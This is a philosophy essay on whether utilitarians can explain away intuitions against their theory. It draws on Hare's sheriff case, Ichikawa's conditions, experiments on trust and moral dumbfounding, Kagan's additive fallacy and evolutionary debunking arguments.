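Hare argues that people need simple rules because nobody can learn a rule with endless exceptions, and because a rule has to apply to situations that are alike in only a few important ways. Someone who made every moral decision from scratch would be like a driver who had to work out at each moment how to use the steering wheel and the brake. People in a hurry also "cook" their calculations. A man in trouble easily persuades himself that a lie will help him a great deal and hurt almost nobody.

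A rule offers little protection against this unless breaking it feels wrong. Good parents therefore give their children strong feelings about lying, breaking promises and killing. Hare dislikes the phrase "rules of thumb" because a navigator who departs from a rule of thumb feels no compunction.

These feelings persist even when someone is sure he ought to break the rule. Hare imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Germany in his luggage, because the police would otherwise pressure her to reveal what her father has been doing. When the border guards ask what is in the trunk, he is certain he ought to lie, but he still feels guilty. He says he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

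Hare illustrates critical thinking, by contrast, with an imagined "archangel" who has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses. The archangel could work out the best action every time and would need no simple rules. Ordinary people can reason like this only to a limited extent. When they do, Hare says, they must be willing to make the same judgement about every exactly similar situation, including those in which they would be in each of the other people's positions. He concludes that they will accept only what is best, all in all, for everyone involved. This makes critical thinking act-utilitarian, meaning that it judges each act by its own consequences.

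### Framing an innocent man

In another well-known case against utilitarianism, a sheriff can prevent a deadly riot only by framing an innocent man and hanging him. The critic stipulates that nobody will ever find out. Fewer people will die if the sheriff hangs the man, so utilitarianism appears to require it, but it seems plainly wrong to most people.

Hare's account suggests why a utilitarian would want to bring people up with a firm aversion to punishing the innocent. A real sheriff would hardly ever know that a riot was coming, that a hanging would stop it, and that the secret would last. He would also be tempted to overestimate the danger, since a quick conviction would make him look competent. If sheriffs were willing to frame people whenever it seemed worthwhile, they would kill innocent people for nothing, and nobody could trust the courts.

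Hare compares such rules to the habit of wearing a seat belt. If seat belts reduced the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increased it in the other 5%, for instance by trapping an unconscious driver in a burning car, it would still be rational to wear one. In Hare's view, someone who rejects a good moral rule because of a rare exception makes the same mistake as someone who refuses to wear a seat belt because cars sometimes catch fire.

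Hare thinks critics of utilitarianism make a complementary mistake. They choose an uncommon case in which following a useful rule would not have the best consequences, and then present people's attachment to the rule as evidence against utilitarianism. But utilitarians want people to have that attachment. Hare expects well-brought-up people to accept the utilitarian answer about the sheriff "only with the greatest repugnance". He says the same about Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save nineteen innocent people from execution by shooting a twentieth himself.

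Hare is therefore explaining the intuition's occurrence and not its content. He accepts that the sheriff of the story ought to hang the man.

### Ichikawa's conditions

Ichikawa (2009) argues in *Explaining Away Intuitions* that an explanation must meet at least three conditions to explain an intuition away. It must make a true psychological claim, that claim must predict the intuition, and the explanation must not rely on the intuition being true. The last condition roughly requires the explanation to imply that people would have had the intuition even if it were false.

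His simplest example is a false memory about a video game. Someone remembers Sonic the Hedgehog collecting gold coins, but Sonic collected gold rings, and Mario collected coins. If she has mixed up the two games, she would remember coins whether or not Sonic collected them, and we have explained her memory away. The explanation fails if she has not mixed them up, however neat it is.

Ichikawa doubts that the three conditions are enough. Someone who has seen many green emeralds may conclude that all emeralds are green. She would have concluded this even if a few emeralds that nobody had seen were another colour, but that does not seem to discredit her conclusion.

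Ichikawa then examines four attempts to explain intuitions away, three of them about knowledge. Ernest Sosa had proposed that if you know something, you would believe it only if it were true. Many people are attracted to a different requirement, that if it were false, you would not believe it. Sosa thinks they confuse the two because each is the contrapositive of the other, which makes them look equivalent. He illustrates the difference with a tap. If the tap leaked, it would not be both leaking and tightly closed, but it doesn't follow that if it were both leaking and tightly closed, it would not leak. Ichikawa finds this explanation fairly plausible, since people often fail to distinguish such claims.

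He is less convinced by John Hawthorne. Suppose you read in *The Times* that Manchester United won. You haven't seen *The Guardian*, but you know it reported the result. It seems you don't know that either both papers correctly reported a win or *The Guardian* made a mistake, but Hawthorne's theory implies that you do. Hawthorne replies that people wrongly deny knowledge of "either–or" claims that are useless to the person who believes them. You believe this one only because you think United won, so if you learned that *The Guardian* had reported a defeat, you could not use the claim to conclude that *The Guardian* was wrong.

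Ichikawa replies with another example of a useless claim. He knows that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, so he knows that Obama was born in Hawaii or Rhode Island. Saying he knows this sounds odd but true, so people do not generally deny knowledge of useless "either–or" claims. Hawthorne could limit his explanation to claims that remind people they might be mistaken. But some of his opponents think people are right to deny knowledge in those cases, so the narrower explanation would no longer identify a mistake that both sides recognise.

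Jason Stanley tries to explain away an intuition about Hannah, who urgently needs to deposit her pay cheque. She asks Bill whether the bank opens on Saturdays, and he says it was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She concludes that Bill doesn't know it will be open this Saturday. Stanley's theory implies that he does know, because nothing important depends on it for him. Stanley suggests that Hannah really wants to find out whether Bill's evidence would be good enough for someone in her position, and that people agree with her because it wouldn't be. Ichikawa objects that people don't generally confuse the question they ask with the one they care about. Suppose he asks whether he looks stylish because he wants to impress a friend. If he hears that the friend is in too bad a mood to be impressed by anything, he does not conclude that he looks unstylish.

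The last example is about ethics. Most people think you should save five drowning people rather than one, but that you should not reach the five by driving over a man trapped on the road. This seems to show that killing is worse than letting die. Tamara Horowitz attributes the difference to a general tendency to give losses more weight than gains. In one experiment she cites, people imagine receiving $300 and then choose between another $100 and a coin toss for either $200 or nothing. Most take the $100. Others imagine receiving $500 and then choose between giving back $100 and tossing a coin to decide whether they give back $200 or nothing. Most of them gamble. In both versions the choice is between a certain $400 and an even chance of $300 or $500, so only the description has changed. Horowitz suggests that people see the man on the road as someone they would lose, and the drowning people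 as people they could gain.

Ichikawa thinks this explanation succeeds, because psychologists have independent evidence for the tendency. But a critic of utilitarianism could agree that people give losses more weight and say they are right to do so when lives are at stake. The two gambles are the same, whereas driving over someone and leaving him to drown are different acts. The experiment shows that people make an error about money, but Horowitz would need a further argument that they make the same error about killing.

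### Testing Hare's explanation

Ichikawa's conditions, together with the probability argument, suggest four questions to ask about an attempt to explain an intuition away:

- Is there evidence for the explanation that does not assume the theory?
- Does it cover this intuition, and not only similar ones?
- Would it work equally well if the intuition were true?
- Does it leave the theory's own support standing?

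Hare has some independent evidence. Anyone can notice that people feel guilty about lying even when they have a good reason to lie, and Ichikawa accepts that informal examples are sometimes enough. A firm rule against punishing the innocent also plausibly does more good than a flexible one. But neither point shows that upbringing alone produces the intuition about the sheriff. The critic may have learned the rule from her parents and later seen for herself why framing people is unjust. Hare would have a stronger case if people with a different upbringing reacted differently to the sheriff, or if the reaction faded once people understood that the rule was not serving its purpose, but he offers no evidence of either.

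Hare has explained a moral sentiment well, but he needs to say more to explain the moral intuition. At the Berlin border he feels guilty, but he is sure that he is doing the right thing. He also describes the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which a naval commander drops depth charges on a submarine although they will kill survivors in the water. The commander is in anguish, but he has decided that he ought to do it. In both examples a strong rule produces a painful feeling but no settled conviction that the act is wrong. The sheriff's critic does have that conviction, since she has considered the stipulated facts and still thinks he may not hang the man.

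He could say that the rule against killing innocent people is so strong that it affects judgement as well as feeling. But the commander breaks that rule too, and many people would agree with his decision. Turning the trolley in Switch also kills an innocent person, yet it seems permissible to Thomson. A simple rule against killing would not lead us to expect such different reactions.

Hare could answer that people learn a more complicated rule, and he does say that we can learn rules we cannot put into words. This rule would have to distinguish the sheriff and the surgeon from the commander and the bystander at the switch. It might, for example, forbid using someone's death as a means of saving others. But many critics of utilitarianism think that this distinction matters morally. If Hare builds it into his explanation, he can no longer point to a mistake that both sides recognise, which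 is the same problem Hawthorne had.

Hare does better at showing that his explanation would work equally well if the intuition were true. Suppose it is always wrong to frame an innocent man. Parents would still teach their children not to do it, and the children would still grow up to find the sheriff's act repugnant. If upbringing is the whole explanation, the reaction is equally likely whether or not the intuition is true, so it favours neither side.

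The critic might reply that she learned that framing people is wrong by generalizing from known cases, as others learn that emeralds are green. Every ordinary case she knows of is wrong, so she expects an unusual one to be wrong too. She would have expected this in any event, but that does not discredit her. Hare would say that ordinary cases are wrong because of the harm they do, and that the stipulations in this case remove that harm. She thinks they are also wrong because the victim is innocent, which is still true of the sheriff's victim.

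Lillehammer uses a comparison like Sturgeon's to argue that an intuition can have a social function and still respond to the facts that make it true. In a world where property rights served no useful purpose, taking other people's things might not be wrong, and people might well not think it was. In the sheriff's case, the consequences change but the victim is still innocent, and most people's verdict stays the same. This lack of change is a fault in the intuition only if total consequences are all that matters.

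Finally, Hare's explanation could threaten utilitarianism. Children also learn from their parents that suffering is bad and that other people's interests matter. If upbringing discredits the intuition about the sheriff, it might discredit these beliefs too. This is a particular problem for Sidgwick, who argues for utilitarianism partly on the ground that it agrees with common-sense morality. He can't count the agreements in its favour and ignore the disagreements unless he has an explanation that applies only to the disagreements. Later utilitarians, including Peter Singer and Joshua Greene, have tried to provide one.

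Hare tries to avoid the problem by using no moral intuitions in critical thinking, only facts and the logic of words such as "ought". In *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, a review of Hare's *Moral Thinking*, Munzer (1984) doubts that this is possible. Hare accepts that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts alone. Utilitarianism is a substantive moral view, so it is hard to see how he could derive it from facts and logic.

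Munzer thinks Hare introduces the missing premise when he treats an act's effects on people's preferences as the feature that matters. Logic may require us to judge similar cases alike, but it does not settle which similarities are relevant. Someone could consistently hold that what matters is whether God finds the act acceptable. If Munzer is right, Hare relies on at least one moral intuition, and he has to explain why he can keep it while rejecting the intuition about the sheriff. He could say that it is a general principle and not a reaction to a strange case, but "innocent people should not be punished" is also a general principle.

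### Could any intuition refute the theory?

Hare claims that his two levels of moral thinking allow him to account for everything his intuitionist opponents appeal to. That may look like a weakness, because if a utilitarian can explain every intuition that conflicts with her theory, it seems that no intuition could refute it. Sidgwick invites the same objection, since he can count useful moral rules as support for his view and dismiss useless ones as exaggerations or relics.

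Sidgwick would reply that we should expect some conflict with common sense, since a theory can't correct people's moral mistakes without disagreeing with them. He says complete agreement would be "almost fatal" to utilitarianism's practical claims, because adopting the theory would not change what anyone did.

This does not allow the utilitarian to explain anything she likes. If her explanation gives people a 90% chance of condemning the sheriff, it gives them only a 10% chance of not condemning him. An explanation that fits both reactions equally well makes neither likely, so it does not help her account for the one she observes. Sidgwick's account does make some findings unlikely. Evidence that societies condemned theft most where it did least harm, or that their strictest rules had nothing to do with anyone's happiness, would count against it.

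Hare's explanation also depends on the conflict being rare. According to Munzer, Hare challenges his opponents to find a real-world preference that is evil but worth satisfying on a utilitarian calculation. Munzer offers the taste for gladiatorial combat in ancient Rome, supposing that huge crowds preferred it to any other entertainment and that the gladiators did not strongly object. Hare says that the Romans should have had chariot races or football instead, which can be just as exciting. Munzer replies that those Romans might have found football boring, and that changing their tastes would have taken time and money they preferred to spend on something else.

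If the facts favoured Munzer, Hare could still say that our revulsion suits modern life and misleads us about Rome. But he would then have to accept that the fights were right, and he would need evidence for his new explanation. A utilitarian can always suggest another explanation, just as a physicist can always blame the equipment, but each untested suggestion makes the position less plausible. Utilitarianism also needs arguments in its favour. If Munzer has found a real gap in Hare's derivation, Hare loses his main argument for the theory, even if he can explain away every intuition against it.

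### The causes of intuitions as an ethical problem

Lillehammer thinks that learning the cause of an intuition discredits it only if people's current reason for it doesn't survive ethical reflection that takes the cause into account, and no better reason is available to them. Suppose a woman's father, a compulsive liar, told her that torturing people for fun is wrong, and she believes it because he said so. Her source was bad, but she can still see that torture causes unbearable pain for no reason. Similarly, a critic who learned her aversion to framing from ordinary cases can still argue that nobody may take an innocent man's life to calm a crowd, a reason that also applies to the sheriff. Psychology alone can't settle whether that reason is a good one, because that is a moral question.

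Lillehammer regards the challenge from causes as partly ethical, and compares it to the challenge from advertising. The Marlboro Man advertisements associated a brand of cigarettes with rugged masculinity and closeness to nature, which have nothing to do with tobacco. A smoker who realises that he chose the brand because of this association may conclude that it was a bad choice. He may also object, on grounds of self-knowledge and autonomy, that the advertiser bypassed his self-control, used desires he would not endorse, and left him unable to make sense of his own decision. Lillehammer thinks we should ask similar questions about whatever causes our moral intuitions, including whether we are willing to let it influence us.

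Hare's explanation does fairly well in this comparison. Someone who learns that her parents trained her to hate the punishment of innocent people will probably be grateful to them. But she can approve of a disposition without trusting it in every case. A fear of heights is useful on cliffs, and a person can be glad to have it while knowing that the glass floor of a tower will hold her. So neither her gratitude nor her training shows whether she is right about the sheriff.

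This sort of reflection relies on moral beliefs that people already have, and a utilitarian will start from different ones than her critic. Lillehammer does not consider this circularity a problem, because people can revise any of these beliefs as they learn more. But it makes an explanation like Hare's unlikely to settle the dispute by itself.

Lillehammer expects some intuitions to survive any plausible account of their causes, including the intuitions that we may care about our own welfare and that we should prevent pointless suffering. People have tested these in practice for a long time. He gives less credit to intuitions about novel or complicated cases. The sheriff's case is partly familiar and partly novel, since people have long tested the rule against punishing the innocent, but the guarantee of secrecy is unlike anything in ordinary experience.

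### Do theorists have to explain hostile intuitions away?

A seminar announcement from Stockholm University raises the question of whether philosophers have to explain away the intuitions that conflict with their theories. Ichikawa thinks there is no general obligation to do so. A philosopher can instead "bite the bullet" by accepting the counterintuitive consequence without explaining why it seems false.

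Ichikawa points out that other researchers regularly reject people's judgments without explaining them. Suppose a survey found that people in one part of the world were especially likely to think the Earth is less than a million years old. Geologists could conclude that those people were wrong without knowing why. Ernest Sosa and Stephen Stich have suggested that when different cultures have different intuitions about knowledge, philosophers do need a theory of why one side goes wrong. Ichikawa doesn't see why. People also make systematic mistakes about probability. In one experiment, many judged that a woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. We would be right to reject their answer even if we had no idea what caused it.

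But an explanation can be valuable to someone who has not made up her mind. If she knows that two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrows at their ends, she can ignore how they look. An explanation can also help in an argument. A man in love may reject all evidence that his girlfriend is untrustworthy, but still listen to a friend who reminds him that he trusts everyone he falls in love with.

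Ichikawa concludes that explaining an intuition away is harder than philosophers often suppose, because it depends on psychological generalisations that may be false. He also concludes that it is less important than they suppose, because some counterintuitive claims are true. He advises philosophers to offer an explanation if they have a plausible one, and otherwise to admit that their theory has a counterintuitive consequence and say why it is worth accepting.

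The first conclusion applies fully to Hare. The second depends on how good the other evidence for a theory is. Geologists can ignore a survey about the age of the Earth because they have overwhelming evidence of other kinds, and, as McMahan observed, no moral theory has support like that. A person who is undecided about utilitarianism has no comparable reason to dismiss her intuition about the sheriff, so if nobody can explain it, it still counts as evidence for her. Hare thought he could prove utilitarianism from the logic of moral language. If he was right, he could have accepted what utilitarianism implies about the sheriff without explaining the contrary intuition. But if the proof has the gap that Munzer describes, Hare needs the psychological explanation of that intuition to be correct.

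## Does one moral reaction contain several judgements?

At the Berlin border, Hare feels guilty about a lie he is sure he ought to tell, so a moral feeling can conflict with a moral judgement. People can also judge different aspects of a single case differently, which gives the utilitarian another reply to Transplant. Someone who calls the surgeon's operation wrong may be judging several things at once: the operation, the sort of man who would perform it, what would happen if hospitals allowed it, and whether the plan would work. The utilitarian can agree with most of these judgements.

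We can call this familiar kind of argument a debundling argument, though that isn't an established term in philosophy. Someone who debunks a reaction claims that it comes from a source that doesn't track the truth, whereas someone who debundles it can accept that every judgement in it is reliable and deny only that those judgements together contradict the theory. Suppose a friend tells you that last night's dinner was terrible, but when you ask why, she says that the waiter was rude and the bill was wrong, though the food was good. She isn't mistaken about the evening, but her complaint isn't evidence that the cook did a bad job.

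The utilitarian still has to show that people's reaction to Transplant is like this. If they judge the act itself to be wrong when asked about it separately, she can reply that their dislike of the surgeon has influenced that judgement. But she then needs independent evidence that they are confused in this way, as she would for any other attempt to explain an intuition away.

### Taking Transplant apart

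Many people will suspect that the plan would fail. A real surgeon could not be sure that the organs would match, that all five transplants would succeed, or that nobody would ask what had happened to the young man. If all the transplants failed, six people would be dead instead of five. Someone who objects to the operation for this reason is making a utilitarian objection.

People may also be thinking about a policy of such killings, which would frighten sick people away from hospitals. A utilitarian would support a law against such killings and want courts to enforce it.

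Another judgement is about the surgeon's character. He is willing to cut up a healthy man who has refused to donate his organs. Most of us rely on doctors to find that unthinkable, and a doctor who doesn't is likely to be dangerous in other situations too. A utilitarian judges character traits by their effects, so she can call him a bad person.

The remaining judgement is that the surgeon must not perform this operation, even if it will succeed and nobody will ever know. The utilitarian has to reject that judgement. Debundling may show that the conflict is smaller than it looked, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If utilitarianism is true, we should still expect people to fear the surgeon and to want a law against what he does, so those reactions hardly count against it, and the critic's evidence is only whatever condemnation of the act is left.

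### Good people who act wrongly

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives a well-known example of how a judgement about an act can differ from a judgement about the person. Clare can save either her own child or several strangers. She saves her child out of love, and the strangers die. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, has to say that Clare acted wrongly. But children do much better when their parents love them this strongly, so it would be wrong for Clare to lose the motive she acted on. Parfit calls such an act blameless wrongdoing.

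A surgeon who refuses to operate in Transplant is in Clare's position. According to utilitarianism he acts wrongly, but the utilitarian need not blame him, because every surgeon should have his horror of killing patients. A surgeon who operates does what utilitarianism requires, but he acts from a disposition that nobody should want in a surgeon.

Hooker says in *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* that most act-consequentialists think guilt, resentment and indignation are appropriate only when, and only because, they do the most good. On that view, public indignation at someone can be appropriate even if his act was right.

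This separates wrongness from indignation, which many people think belong together. Hooker discusses a definition of morality in terms of the reactions appropriate to an act. If calling an act wrong just means that it deserves indignation, the utilitarian can't say that the surgeon's act deserves indignation but was right. She has to say that the indignation is useful, not that he deserves it. But people who are furious with the surgeon think he does deserve it, and they would not be satisfied to hear that their anger keeps hospitals safe.

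Mason (2002), in *Against Blameless Wrongdoing*, questions this separation on consequentialist grounds. She argues that the "act" a consequentialist should evaluate includes all its motives and side effects. If so, we can't assess the operation by counting survivors and then assess the surgeon's ruthlessness separately. A killing that includes a dangerous motive may do more harm than good overall, in which case the utilitarian could agree that it is wrong. But the critic can change the case again by stipulating that the surgeon retires the next morning and never harms anyone else.

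### Do people judge the act and the agent separately?

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told 195 Americans about two people who had given opinions on Footbridge. One approved of pushing the large man because it is better to save five lives than one, and the other disapproved because killing is just wrong. Participants rated the person who disapproved as more moral and more trustworthy, by slightly more than one standard deviation on each scale, which is a large difference by the standards of psychology research.

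The researchers then used a trust game, in which a participant decides how much of a small sum to give to a partner. The experimenter multiplies the gift, and the partner decides how much to return. In a hypothetical version with 219 participants, they gave 63% of the sum to a partner who opposed pushing and 40% to one who favoured it. With real money and 144 participants, the figures were 59% and 40%.

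The participants who approved of pushing matter most for debundling. If people judged others only by whether they gave the right verdict, these participants would have preferred the person who agreed with them. In the hypothetical game, they rated the two people as equally moral and equally trustworthy, and they expected the one who opposed pushing to return more money. In a later experiment, participants who approved of pushing rated an opponent of pushing as more moral than a supporter. So some people think the sacrifice is right but don't think better of someone who recommends it, which is the combination of judgements the utilitarian wants.

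People's judgements of character also varied when the verdict stayed the same. In one experiment, 292 participants rated someone who approved of pushing as more moral if he had found the decision very difficult than if he had found it very easy. People can also trust one person more but judge another to be more moral. In another experiment, a soldier is caught in a trap, and his leader can either stab him in the heart or leave him for the enemy to torture to death. The 145 participants trusted a person who approved of the killing with more money than a person who opposed it (64%, against 51%), but they rated the opponent as more moral.

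However, most people also condemned the act when researchers asked about it separately. In each Footbridge experiment that reports the figure, about 70% said the man on the bridge should not push the stranger. Their low opinion of people who would push him did not replace their judgement about pushing.

The two judgements also change together. In Switch, where the one workman's death is a side effect, most participants thought it right to divert the trolley, and the preference for people who opposed the sacrifice largely disappeared. A group of 122 gave 59% of their money to someone who would divert the trolley and 53% to someone who would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The critic can explain this easily: people distrust someone who would push a man off a bridge because pushing him is wrong, and they don't have the same objection to diverting the trolley. The utilitarian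 would prefer to say that pushing seems wrong because only an untrustworthy person would do it. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right, because the researchers varied what participants knew about the other person, not what participants thought of the act. The people being judged had also only given an opinion about the sacrifice, not carried it out.

Bostyn and Roets repeated the main finding in 2017, according to FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications. A later article argues, as its title puts it, that *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023). (A deontologist thinks that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences.)

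### Why we can't simply subtract the parts

A utilitarian might accept that some condemnation of the act remains, but argue that it is very slight. She could measure how strongly people condemn the surgeon, then subtract the parts that come from their dislike of him and their fear for hospitals.

Kagan's *The additive fallacy* (1988) attacks the assumption behind this kind of calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains his criticism with two cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his die, but Jones seems just as bad. Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

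Kagan replies that this method assumes a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. That in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But killing does seem much worse than letting die in other pairs, such as Horowitz's example of the drowning people and the man trapped on the road. If both comparisons are equally good, the method proves that killing both is and isn't worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kagan also asks why the contributions should be added rather than, for example, multiplied.

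Outside ethics, the value of a whole is often not the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* mentions tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, and a team of mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individuals.

Suppose someone condemns the surgeon with a strength of 10. If we tell her that he is a kind man who is desperate to save his patients, her condemnation falls to 5. If we tell her instead that the killing could never affect anyone's trust in hospitals, it also falls to 5. Subtraction suggests that his character accounts for 5 points and the danger to hospitals for the other 5, which leaves nothing for the act. But perhaps the act alone has a strength of 2.5, and each of the other features doubles it:

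2.5 × 2 × 2 = 10

Removing either feature halves the total, and removing both leaves 2.5. The utilitarian's subtraction would have hidden the judgement that conflicts with her theory.

The critic also can't assume that the killing will still seem wrong once the other features of the case are removed. Killing one person to save five might seem wrong only when there is also a bad motive or a danger to other patients. To find out, we have to remove all the other features at once and ask people about the case that is left.

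### Julie and Mark

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues tried something similar with a different subject. In their story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark are travelling together in France during a college vacation. One night they decide to have sex. Julie is on the pill and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer.

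An interviewer asked 31 students at the University of Virginia whether this was OK, and challenged those who said it wasn't. The story ruled out some objections, such as inbreeding. At first, 20% said it was OK, and by the end 32% did. Haidt says many of the others finished with something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He calls this moral dumbfounding, which means stubbornly maintaining a moral judgement, while puzzled, without reasons to support it.

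If Haidt is right, people can go on condemning an act after they have lost every reason they gave for doing so. A critic of utilitarianism might welcome this, since an intuition is not supposed to depend on other beliefs. But a utilitarian could reply that if a verdict stays the same whatever we change in the story, it doesn't seem to respond to the facts.

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) doubted that the participants had accepted the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The secrecy scored 83 on average. The claim that sex would not damage the siblings' relationship scored about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

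The researchers then interviewed 28 other students using roughly Haidt's method, and 21 of them disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, although most dropped reasons they had given earlier. Of the 21, 15 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. These 15 looked dumbfounded, but all 21 then said they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

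In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to disapprove. They surveyed 53 students at intervals over a semester. Only 14 both believed the story's assurances and thought breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if nobody gets hurt. Four of the 14 had said the siblings' behaviour was not OK. After interviews, only one still disapproved without being able to reconcile this with his other answers. That is about 2% of the sample, whereas Haidt's figures suggest 68%.

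The utilitarian can use these findings. A reader of Transplant may accept for the sake of argument that nobody will ever find out, but still expect the surgeon to get caught. She would then be condemning an operation that she expects to end badly, which the utilitarian condemns too. The critic needs people who believe the stipulations and still think it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate.

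But disbelief may also result from condemnation. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, so some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they had already condemned them. In the last study, the students gave their verdict four weeks before they said what they believed, so the correlation does not show which came first. The samples were also small groups of undergraduates. Some further evidence supports Haidt. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of online notes, points out that he never published the original study, but it also quotes a later chapter in which he and Fredrik Bjorklund report that giving people another mental task increased dumbfounding without changing their verdicts.

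Some students had a reason to object other than disbelief in the story. In the last study, 42% said that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. Someone who thinks the same about killing an unwilling patient disagrees with utilitarianism rather than misunderstanding the story. Yet when the researchers asked these students why such acts are inherently wrong, about 71% of their answers mentioned bad consequences in general. That fits Hare's picture of people who have absorbed a useful rule, but it doesn't show that they would give up the rule when it did no good.

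### Can an invented case isolate the act?

If people can't accept what an example stipulates, perhaps philosophers should stop using examples like Transplant. Guy Crain has criticised them partly because they look nothing like the decisions people usually face. Stoner and Swartwood (2025), in *In Defense of the Trolley Method*, reply that the examples are meant to test a particular belief, not to look like ordinary decisions. Transplant tests the belief that it is permissible to kill one person to save five, and most readers find they don't accept it.

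Stoner and Swartwood compare this to a clinical trial. Researchers test whether a new cancer drug works under controlled conditions, and a doctor later decides whether it would suit a particular patient. It would be absurd to complain that the trial didn't resemble the doctor's consultation. They also say that an extreme case can make a principle clearer. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another, empty door. Many people think there is no point in switching to the remaining door. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, it is obvious that the contestant should switch.

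The comparisons are fair, but both involve a check that Transplant lacks. Anyone who doubts the answer about the doors can play the game fifty times with a friend, and researchers can see whether the patients' tumours shrink. We also learn little about a drug from a trial if the patients secretly don't take it, and Royzman and colleagues found a similar problem among their readers. Stoner and Swartwood accept that some examples fail because most readers find the stipulations difficult or impossible to imagine, but they consider this a mistake in using the method, not a fault in the method. So whether Transplant is a good counterexample depends partly on what its readers can believe. Philosophers could borrow Royzman's procedure by asking readers whether they believe that the operation will succeed and stay secret, and counting only the verdicts of those who do.

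Stoner and Swartwood also warn against drawing practical conclusions from such cases. Imagining a terrorist with a ticking bomb may persuade someone that torture is not wrong in every conceivable situation, but it doesn't follow that real governments should consider using it. Similarly, a utilitarian can accept that her theory permits the killing in Transplant and still oppose allowing it in real hospitals. This answers people who worry about the policy, but not people who think it is wrong for the surgeon in the story to operate.

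One of their examples bears on the surgeon's character. To show that a surgeon's life story is irrelevant, they invent Sara, a divorced, thirty-seven-year-old mother of two who has large student loans and worries that she gets too attached to her patients. They ask whether she should murder one innocent person to save five of them. They mean this as a gentle parody, but it is also an informal test of debundling. Sara is not cold or ruthless, and the killing still seems wrong. If people objected mainly to the surgeon's ruthlessness, the operation should seem more acceptable when a warmer surgeon performs it.

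The utilitarian could answer that anyone who went through with the operation would have to be more ruthless than Sara sounds. But Sara hasn't done anything yet. Suppose she knows that the operation would succeed and stay secret, and she is deciding whether she may go ahead. If it seems to us that she may not, we are judging the operation she is considering, because she hasn't committed a murder we could condemn her for.

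## Does the evolution of morality undermine all moral intuitions?

If it still seems wrong for Sara to operate, the utilitarian can ask where that judgement came from. Our ancestors lived in small groups and depended on one another, so a horror of killing companions probably helped them leave descendants. In that case, the operation might seem wrong to us whether or not it is. But natural selection probably also gave us our concern for the five patients. Some philosophers conclude that evolution discredits moral intuitions in general, including the ones utilitarians rely on.

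### The form of a debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the structure that arguments of this kind share:

- Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

Suppose a juror tosses a coin to decide whether the defendant is guilty. Once she admits that the coin explains her belief, she can't reasonably keep that belief. The coin toss is only an undercutting defeater, because the defendant may still be guilty. Kahane's own example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

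To establish the causal premise, a debunker has to show that good reasons could not have influenced the process that produced the belief. An irrelevant factor somewhere in the belief's history is not enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation as he did because he had an agonising skin disease, which is said to cause self-loathing. Even if he had the disease, it may only have drawn his attention to something he had good reason to believe.

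Kahane says that a belief's origins matter most when the person who holds it can give no further reasons for it. We can assess an argument for a view without asking how someone came to hold that view. But if she simply finds a claim compelling, discrediting whatever made it compelling may leave her with nothing else to support it. This makes moral intuitions an obvious target for challenges based on their origins.

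The philosopher Shaun Nichols distinguishes two types of debunking. In process debunking, the source of a belief is defective. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* gives his example of wishful thinking, which we know leads people astray about their health and exam results. In best-explanation debunking, the best explanation of the belief does not require the belief to be true, as Harman argued about Room 306. Arguments from evolution can take either form, and a reply to one form may not work against the other.

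### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism, the view that some claims about what is good or right are true independently of anyone's attitudes. She begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

Nearly everyone thinks that they have a reason to do what keeps them alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have endangered themselves and attacked their young, and so left fewer descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that they should return favours, which suggests that such tendencies are older than language.

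Street thinks that people inherit a tendency to feel that certain situations call for certain responses, and that culture and reflection then turn these feelings into moral judgements. But if we had evolved like lions, among whom males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral views would presumably be different too. She admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

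Realists have to explain how natural selection relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Because so many sets of values are possible, most of ours would probably be wrong. Street finds this conclusion far-fetched and expects realists to dislike it too.

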